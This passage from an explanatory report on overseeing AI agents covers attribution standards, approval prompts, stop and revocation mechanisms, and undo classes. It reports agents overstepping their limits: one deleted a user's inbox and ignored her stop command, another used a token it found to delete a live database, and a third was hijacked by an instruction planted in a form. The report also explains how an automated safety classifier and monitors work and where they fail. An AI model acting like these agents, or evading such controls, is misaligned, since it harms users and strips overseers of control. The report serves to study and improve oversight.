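| SPIFFE | Short-lived credentials that prove which program is calling | Rules on what the program may do |
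| OAuth 2.0 | Delegation from a user to one agent | Chains of several agents |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A common way to connect agents to tools, with OAuth for access | Separate access checks for each tool on a server |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Descriptions that agents publish about themselves, which can be signed | Independent confirmation that the descriptions are true |

They found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace an action back to the person who started it.

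The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the problem, though slowly. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from February, proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards to agents. It lists standards the project might use, including OAuth and SPIFFE. NIST also sought public comment on open questions, such as how to tie an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions, and received over 600 responses. The first phase would cover only agents within a company, not external agents from untrusted sources, whose actions are hardest to attribute. Galluzzo (2026) still described the project as planned in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk on 10 November.

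The IETF has gone further on technical detail. One of its working groups adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with an official group draft in September 2026. The July version of the Kasselman draft required audit logs to include the agent's identifier and, where there is one, the user who delegated authority. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a related draft by an Anthropic employee, addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. It would give each agent an identifier that can never be reassigned. Otherwise, a newer agent could inherit an old identifier and appear responsible for the earlier agent's actions. These documents are still drafts, so a company that adopts them now may have to change its systems later.

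### Signed payment mandates

A token with permission to make purchases shows that an agent may spend a user's money, but not what the user wanted to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds this information through mandates, which are signed records of a user's instructions. As South described the protocol in October 2025, an Intent Mandate records the general request, and a Cart Mandate records approval of a specific purchase. The agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself if the user has authorized the purchase in advance and the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate.

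Mandates would help in the case of the agent that bought a plane ticket to Japan when its user wanted supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. An Intent Mandate for "baking supplies under 40 euros" would have given the airline grounds to refuse the sale, or the user strong evidence for a refund claim. A broader mandate, such as "whatever I need to make a Japanese cheesecake", would have been much less useful.

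*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, proposes tying each approval to a hash of one transaction's details, such as the payer, payee, amount and currency. If any of these details changes, the payment system rejects the approval. Each approval works only once, although restoring a system to an earlier state could make a used approval look unused.

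Under such a scheme, the retailer's agent could not use an approval for customer 118 to pay customer 204. But the approval screen also has to show whatever distinguishes the right payee from the wrong one. If the employee had seen only a surname and an amount, she might have approved the payment to customer 204 herself, and the scheme would not have prevented it.

### Hard cases

An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. If a thief stole the returns agent's token and used it to issue refunds, the payment service's log would attribute the refunds to employee 31 and her agent. Kasselman and colleagues describe proof tokens that prevent this. The agent signs each request with a private key that never leaves its own system, so the stolen token is useless by itself. If the thief takes over the machine that holds the key, however, the log will again be wrong, because an entry proves only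 that someone used the credential.

When agents share an API key, which is a long password for software, the service cannot tell them apart, so the log is accurate but doesn't show which agent acted. The retailer also cannot cancel the key without stopping all of them. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. Kasselman and colleagues consider fixed API keys unsuitable for agents because the keys don't convey identity and tend to stay in use for a long time.

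A hijacked agent is harder to deal with because it passes every check. If the returns agent follows an instruction planted in a return form and refunds a stranger, the token is genuine, the agent is the right one and the refund is within its limits. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate powers. The log correctly identifies the agent but is misleading about authority, since the employee never wanted this refund. To correct it, an investigator must find where the instruction came from. Booth and colleagues therefore list tracking the sources of prompts and data among the areas NIST's project might cover.

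Attribution also becomes difficult when an agent's work involves several companies. Suppose the returns agent asks a courier's agent to confirm that the coat has arrived, and the courier's agent asks a warehouse company. According to South, OAuth works well within one organisation but may fall short across several. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the retailer's agent exchange its token for a signed grant, which the courier's authorization server would exchange for its own token. This works only if the courier already has a reason to trust the retailer's server. To protect the employee's privacy, the courier might record only that an agent of the retailer made the request. Tracing a mistake by the warehouse back to the employee would then require records from all three companies.

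Some agents also act for several people at once, such as an agent in a team's chat channel whose members have different permissions. South reports that no popular protocol supports this. By default, Besanson requires authority from everyone with a say in the action, which is safer than accepting any one person's but could leave the agent waiting when someone is away.

### The anonymity objection

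Linking agents to people creates risks for those people, most of whom do nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. IDs could also help attackers. A leaked log might reveal which agents belong to wealthy users and which websites those agents visit, and an attacker could plant instructions on those sites. Chan also warns in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that attackers might use the systems that link IDs to people to impersonate someone.

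Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the responsible person's identity. A website would see only an identifier, and the intermediary would reveal the person's name if, for example, a court needed it. Internet service providers already do something similar when they give criminal investigators information about customers. South describes a cryptographic alternative that lets an agent prove a single fact, such as that it is allowed to access medical data, without revealing whose agent it is. Fitting this method into existing identity systems remains difficult.

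The intermediary largely addresses the worry that every website will learn who its visitors are, but it protects the whistleblower less well, who must trust it to refuse improper requests and keep its records secure. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions, and they accept that identity binding will not suit every use of agents. Giving an agent a different identifier on each website would prevent the sites from combining their records to track its user, but it would also make it harder to investigate an agent that had caused harm on several sites.

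### Attribution and legal responsibility

Even a complete and accurate record would not determine who must compensate the customer whose order history leaked. Chan and colleagues argue that identity binding can provide evidence, for instance that an agent entered into a contract on someone's behalf. But they note that the person bound to an agent may not be fully responsible for what it does. Otsuka and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. They add that the EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside the authority its user gave it.

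In the retailer's case, the token identifies employee 31, who made a reasonable request. The retailer chose to let the agent pay refunds and send emails without approval. The company that built the agent may have designed a customer search that relied on surnames, and the model developer trained the model that picked the wrong result. The employee is the easiest person to blame because her name is in the log, but she may have been unable to see which customer the agent had chosen. To judge her part fairly, an investigator would also need to know what appeared on her screen and whether she could have stopped the payment.

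## Intervention: approving, interrupting and shutting down

To keep the 134 euros from going to the wrong customer, employee 31 would have needed a warning before the payment and a control that could hold it. Chan and colleagues call this combination an oversight layer. It consists of a monitoring system that detects when a run needs outside intervention and an interface for intervening. The user, a manager who reviews the agents her staff use, or a trusted automated system may then refuse an action or supply missing information, such as which of the two customers had returned the coat.

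An employee needs both a warning before a payment goes out and a way to hold it. A stop button doesn't help if all she sees is "Refund completed". Chan and colleagues are also unsure that the market will supply enough of these controls, because a company that profits from agents' purchases has little reason to let users restrict them.

### Ways to intervene

A plan preview shows the steps an agent intends to take, so that a person can approve or reject the whole run at once. The retailer's agent might have listed "find the customer, refund 134 euros, send a confirmation". The employee would reasonably have approved this plan, because the mistake came later, when the search returned two customers. Step confirmation requires approval before a single tool call. It could have caught the mistake if the prompt had included details that distinguished the two customers.

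The other interventions happen while the agent is running. Pausing stops the agent before its next tool call and keeps its history so that it can resume. In a takeover, a person carries out the next steps, such as entering a password in the agent's browser, and may then hand control back. Revoking the agent's credentials makes services refuse its requests, and shutting it down ends its process.

| Intervention | What the person does | What may still go ahead |
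|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | Accepts or rejects the intended steps | Steps that depart from the plan |
| Step confirmation | Allows or refuses one tool call | Every call that needs no confirmation |
| Pause | Holds the agent before its next call | Calls already sent; scripts already running |
| Takeover | Does the next steps herself | Background tasks that the agent started |
| Credential revocation | Cancels the agent's access token | Jobs that a service has already accepted; tokens held by sub-agents |
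| Shutdown | Ends the agent's process | Queued jobs, scheduled scripts and remote sub-agents |

### What a stop leaves running

Suppose the returns agent has placed forty refunds in the payment company's queue when the employee notices something is wrong. She presses "cancel" and the software confirms the cancellation. The retailer revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process ends. The forty refunds still go out, because the payment company accepted them earlier and doesn't check the token again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) analyses a case of this kind and points out that cancelling a task under MCP or A2A, the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, is only a request. A remote service can acknowledge it while the work continues.

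Zhu and Wang propose a two-step remedy. The retailer first retires the authority behind the run, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each service then installs a fence, a check that blocks any action relying on the retired authority at the moment it would be carried out, whatever queue or sub-agent it came through. In a small set of simulated tests, an action the agent had already scheduled went ahead in two runs that used cancellation alone, and in one run where the authority had been retired but there was no fence. The fence blocked the action in both runs that used the two steps together. If a service provides no evidence that it has stopped, the method reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success. The method works only if every service involved cooperates, and it does not reverse refunds issued before the fence was in place.

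Sub-agents need the same treatment. In the design *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes, revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those its sub-agents hold. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that stopping a group of agents requires a reliable record of every task one agent has handed to another. Without that record, the retailer could shut down the returns agent and never learn that a payments agent was still working on a task the returns agent had given it.

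A shutdown can also stop more than it should. If the payments agent serves two departments, shutting it down for one interrupts the other. Zhu and Wang would let it continue only the work that the other department's authority independently supports. Since a mistaken stop can be expensive, *Distributional AGI Safety* also calls for procedures to resume a run safely once someone has established that it was harmless.

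None of this works if the stop depends on the agent obeying it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. No approval point in the software enforced her instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. It also warns of agents that obey a stop command without checking who sent it. A competitor who could send such commands to the retailer's agents could halt refunds at will.

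### The cost of asking

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them all takes 8.3 hours, which may well be longer than doing the job by hand. If the software requests approval only for the 40 actions it rates as riskiest, the person needs 20 minutes, but nobody reviews the other 960, and any errors among them go through.

The result therefore depends on how well the software rates risk. A rating based on the amount of money would probably let the retailer's refund through, since 134 euros is an ordinary sum, and would not flag the email. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, suggest asking for approval before changes that are consequential or hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. The email meets the last condition because customer 118 had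 never asked an agent to do anything with her order history.

Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, to see which controls they described. Thirty-seven documents clearly showed monitoring traces, but only six clearly showed where approval points or other checkpoints were placed. Placement matters because a checkpoint that comes after a payment has gone out can't prevent it. A buyer who reads such documents can often learn what an agent records but not when a person could stop it. The sample was not representative, however, and a system may have controls that its documentation omits.

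Even a well-placed approval prompt can go out of date. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that when an agent operates a screen, what it shows can change between the check and the action. An employee might approve a click on the "Refund" button in the top row of a list, but the list could then refresh and put a different customer in that row. To catch this, the software would have to check the row again just before clicking.

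A reviewer who checks actions one at a time can also miss gradual drift, where each step looks sensible but the sequence ends in a violation. *The Law of Stop* cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most such violations three to four steps before they happened. Such a monitor could alert the reviewer when a sequence needs attention.

### How users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work from the agent's start to its next stop.

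Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the system, from approving each action to watching for trouble. In Baum and Laux's terms, they turn from gates into switches. That reading is reasonable, but the figures could have other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people changing that setting.

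In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it only because they already had enough help. The data do not show how many harmful actions users stopped or how many they noticed too late.

On Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which are the hardest to check. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

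### Auto mode

When users are asked to approve each action, they rarely refuse. Anthropic reports approval rates of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high rate does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they give more thought to a rare question about the whole task than to a frequent one about a single command.

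Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated reviewer. The agent can read files and edit files in the project without review. Other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. A blocked agent must look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

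The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the classifier. It also withholds useful evidence. At the retailer, such a classifier would receive a request for a refund and a call that paid customer 204, but not the search result listing two customers. It could hold every refund whose recipient the agent had chosen, but it could not tell whether the agent had chosen the right customer.

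Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

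To compare auto mode with human reviewers, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

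The falling catch rate affects whether a reviewer should see 1,000 prompts or only 40. As a rough guide, assume that she catches 17% of errors in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the remaining 950, and that errors occur evenly through the run. She then catches about 5.6% of all errors. If she sees only 40 prompts, she catches 17% of the errors in them, which is more in total if those 40 contain at least a third of all errors. On these assumptions, selecting prompts with even a mediocre risk rating catches more errors than asking about everything.

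Having a person review the commands that auto mode let through would have added little in this experiment, because testers refused only six of those 116 commands. They might have done better if they had seen only those prompts, but the experiment did not test this. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

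In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still passed, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

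### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules might avoid both constant prompts and reliance on a classifier. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the US who did not work in software, after preregistering the hypotheses and analysis. Each participant supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions during a day of email and travel. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance for $12, reading bank transactions, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

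Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, which included all seven that overreached. The last group began by setting four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
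|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40% |
| Model decides what to refer | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46% |
| Rules written in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 67% |

The group with rules blocked the least. Its adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the rate with the model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules did not reliably save time when setup time was included.

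Participants mostly postponed their decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions without stopping anything necessary. Their choice was understandable, because they could not have known this when they wrote the rules.

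The middle row of the table may matter more for automated oversight. The model detected every overreaching action and referred it to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a participant might have wanted the insurance. But in the group with rules, participants approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. Participants reported feeling highly in control in all three designs, so this feeling was a poor indicator of how well they were protected.

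The day was simulated, with no real money or private data at stake, and the four categories were coarse. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after random assignment ended, but the result was similar among the first 94 participants, who were all randomly assigned, with a 25-point gap between the group with rules and the group that approved everything. The experiment compared whole designs, so it does not show why people with rules approved more. A narrower rule, such as "allow refunds only to the customer named on the return form", might have worked better than "ask before spending".

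### Faults without a warning

In Yan's experiment, each prompt described the action in plain language. Reviewers of finished work often get no such description. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they supervised a coding agent on six short tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct; in two, it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks; and in two, it failed the checks, with a comment pointing out the problem. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

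Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

Participants did more than run the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so inactivity was not the main cause. But in 23 tasks they did only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the agent's code was meant to keep a running total of charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error, since the total should have been zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five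 of these they failed to see what it meant.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the second group had only six people. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, and participants had less reason to be careful than they would with real software, so the 39% is not a general detection rate. The gap between confidence and performance is the more useful finding, because it means an organisation would get a misleading answer if it asked its reviewers whether they had checked properly.

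### Does supervising agents erode the skill it requires?

These experiments each lasted a single session. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the longer-term effect is worse, because supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reliable oversight requires knowledge of the task, awareness of the current situation and critical judgment.
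2. People keep these abilities through practice, and an agent that does the work takes the practice away.
3. As agents become more reliable, people intervene less often, pay less attention and fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.
4. Overseers are therefore least prepared for rare and difficult failures, which is when they matter most.
5. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals reward output that is easy to approve, which makes oversight worse still.

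The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, which is that operators become less able to take over from a machine as it does more.

Some evidence supports the claim that oversight depends on skill. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the pattern is what one would expect.

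The evidence that supervision destroys skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people who use AI to write essays or do other work. This research shows at most that delegating a task can weaken the ability to do it. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment reported that their coding skills were "getting rusty". To test the claim properly, researchers would need to follow supervisors for months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

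The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment doesn't fill this gap. It happened within a session, so it shows lost attention, which a break might restore, rather than lost skill. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants improved. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of silent defects in the next round, up from 28%. Some of that gain may have come from getting used to the tasks, but it suggests that supervision can teach people something if they find out what they missed, which they often don't in ordinary use.

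Anthropic's usage data are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that experienced users stop watching. But the rise in interruptions does not rule out a loss of skill, since a person can interrupt often and still miss important errors. The claim about training is the most speculative, because Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop and do not show that it has happened.

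They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects, so experience alone does not seem to be enough for people to adapt.

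Another reply is that designers can improve the interface. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and list many ways to do so. An overseer could write down her own answer before seeing the agent's, or review related actions as a batch. They add that employers can provide other remedies, such as breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI and a rule that nobody approves work from which they benefit. Most of these measures haven't been tested with AI agents. Yan's results are a reason to test them before relying on them, because rules written in advance looked like an improvement but led to weaker protection. The most promising changes give people the evidence they need. For example, the retailer's software could compare the email's recipient with the owner of the order history and display "These are different customers". An employee could act on that warning without being especially vigilant.

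The remaining reply is that automated reviewers can take over routine approvals. Anthropic's experiment supports this for clearly dangerous commands, and a company can test such a reviewer by replaying old runs. But the irony of automation still applies, because the reviewer removes the easy cases and leaves people with a few hard ones and less practice at judging them. If the retailer's employees see two questionable refunds a month instead of two hundred a day, they will be less tired, but they may also be less familiar with how refunds go wrong.

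Mitchell and colleagues suggest finding out by planting known errors and seeing whether people catch them. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. If the retailer can control that risk, it could occasionally insert a fake request to email one customer's order history to another. If employees approved most of these requests, the approval point would not be protecting customers, and the retailer would do better to remove the agent's ability to email order histories.

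## Reversibility: which actions can be undone

Approval in advance is less urgent for an action that someone can undo later. Whether an action can be undone can depend on how it is carried out as well as on what it does. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, with a single request to the cloud provider Railway. According to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call Railway's programming interface directly. Deletions made that way took effect immediately, with no option to undo them. If the same data had been deleted from Railway's dashboard, the customer would have had 48 hours to cancel.

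PocketOS's founder at first thought the data was lost, but Railway then recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on the route it takes and the means of recovery available at the time.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *EvoUndo* that whether a change can be undone depends heavily on the recovery commands available. They collected 197 model-written changes to agents' own software that were useful but had faulty undo procedures. A program with full knowledge of the earlier states could undo 48 of them using a basic set of recovery commands, and 191 using a larger set.

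### Restoration, compensation and repair

Exact restoration brings back the earlier state. Compensation reaches a state that the principal accepts as equivalent, although traces remain. For example, if the retailer charges back the 134 euros, its accounts will show two extra entries and perhaps a fee. Repair only limits the damage, such as when the retailer asks customer 204 to delete the email and warns customer 118.

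Restoration and compensation can differ only slightly. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a tool create a table in a small database and then deleted the table. Deleting it usually restored the database, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action reversible within a budget k if its outcomes can be undone at a cost of at most k. A charge-back that costs 20 euros is worth making to recover a refund of 134 euros, but not one of 15. The paper also distinguishes weak reversibility, where some course of events leads from each outcome back to the original state, from strong reversibility, where a plan guarantees the return. If the customer can successfully dispute the charge-back, the refund is only weakly reversible.

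An action's reversibility is separate from its severity. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS recovered its deleted data, but only after a 30-hour outage. Conversely, nobody can recall a refund confirmation once the right customer has read it, but there is no need to.

Undoing a mistake also requires someone to notice it. The retailer's mistake is realistic. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. In a separate test, they told 13 agents that an action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the earlier state. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted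 even though a search had reported a second matching record, and 11 of these mentioned the doubt to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An undo tool can make agents act more readily while leaving users unaware that there is anything to undo. The test used older models, though, and the study's newest models were more careful about second records.

### Three conditions and five classes

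Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The copy has to be made first because an action may destroy the information needed to reverse it. If an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, nobody can work out the old limit from the new one. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for coordinating several agents, therefore requires each change to have a registered undo step before it runs.

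Waghmare and Sufi then sort actions into five classes. The retailer examples in the table are invented.

| Class | Criterion | Example at the retailer | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Searching for a customer | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing an internal note after saving the old version | Act, then notify |
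| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | A refund that the retailer can charge back | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access or availability | Locking a customer's account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction without a copy, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Emailing an order history to the wrong customer | Never without explicit authorisation |

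An action's worst effect determines its class, and unknown tools count as R4. Rules can lower the class when a tool is called with particular arguments, such as those that run a file edit only as a preview. A confirmed copy of the earlier state can lower some actions to R1, but nothing can lower the class of a disclosure.

The 134-euro refund is R2 if the retailer can charge it back for a known fee, and R3 if customer 204 has spent the money and the retailer has to pursue her for it. It is not R1, because she has received the money and the retailer needs a payment company to get it back. The email is R4 as soon as she receives it.

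In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) rate similar actions almost the opposite way. Their four-class scheme treats a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. Each view fits some cases. A correction works well if the first email gave the wrong delivery date, but it cannot undo the disclosure of someone's order history. A payment's class depends on whether a charge-back is available. A single label for "send email" or "issue refund" will therefore often be wrong.

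### Evidence for the classes

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a draft registry of 536 tools that agents can reach through the tool protocol MCP. They rated 333 as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are rated irreversible. Agents may use some tools far more than others, so these counts don't show how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls on its public interface, or about 8,000 calls, were irreversible. A model judged each call separately, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share could be higher elsewhere.

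MCP lets toolmakers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no label for compensation. For 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, the labels led to a different class from the one in the registry. In 61 of those cases, the difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask for approval.

It is unclear how often the registry is right. It was drafted with AI assistance, and one author then reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. He rated 148 of them, and 75 of his ratings matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The disagreement was greatest for R1, where he kept the rating for one of 31 tools. This matters because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking or having an approved budget. Some differences arose from unclear definitions, such as whether to count a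 notification that a change incidentally triggers, and some of the AI's suggestions were mistaken. The review therefore does not measure the registry's accuracy, but it gives good reason to test the R1 labels before relying on them.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks to see where different rules would have required approval. One rule required approval before every action that changed something. Their own guard used the reversibility classes, but once an agent had read any data during a session, the guard treated every call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination was on an approved list.

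| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions but also led to nine more requests. It caught all 11 only because the researchers treated fetching a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can put private data into the page's address. When they treated fetching as ordinary reading, the number caught fell back to 18. The 29 actions also don't cover every successful attack, because in 18 of the 47 runs where attacks succeeded, the researchers could not tie the success to a particular action.

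All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A replay also cannot show whether a person would have refused the actions, and people often approve dangerous ones. The result is stronger evidence for tracking what an agent has read than for the five classes, which did not reduce the number of approval requests.

### Later work

Restoring an earlier state can be dangerous even when the saved copy is exact. Suppose the agent changes the return period in a policy file from 30 days to 14, and a colleague then adds a paragraph about opening hours. Replacing the file with the saved copy corrects the return period but deletes the colleague's paragraph.

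Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing such an edit. The first restored the whole saved file, or snapshot. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove the agent's edit while keeping later ones. They tested each on four versions of a small text file that differed only in characters and line endings.

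| After the agent's edit | Restore the snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Her work erased, 4 of 4 | Left alone, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and her work kept, 4 of 4 |
| Colleague edits the same line | Her work erased, 4 of 4 | Left alone, 4 of 4 | Left alone, 4 of 4 |

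In the cases marked "left alone", the software kept the current file and left the decision to a person. These figures show that the problem exists, but the files were too similar for the figures to be treated as success rates, and nobody edited the files while a restoration was under way.

In other systems too, undoing an agent's action can remove a colleague's later work. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that a colleague had since added. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only the original and final states would have reported success.

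The three conditions do not cover this loss, because a colleague is not an outside party. Waghmare and Sufi therefore also require, in their conclusion, that later work be protected before an action is claimed to be restorable. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, calls this goal selective undo, meaning that the result should be as if the mistaken operation had never happened but all the later ones had. This is hard if later operations depended on the mistake. If an employee had already refused a customer's return because of the 14-day limit, correcting the file would not reverse the refusal.

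### Searching for an undo before acting

The classes depend on someone deciding in advance how reversible each tool is. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead have software look for a way back each time an agent is about to change something. For each tool, a person first lists the actions that could undo it and any conditions. The software then checks these entries against the current data, assembles a sequence of undo steps and scores each step from 0 to 1:

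- An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry.
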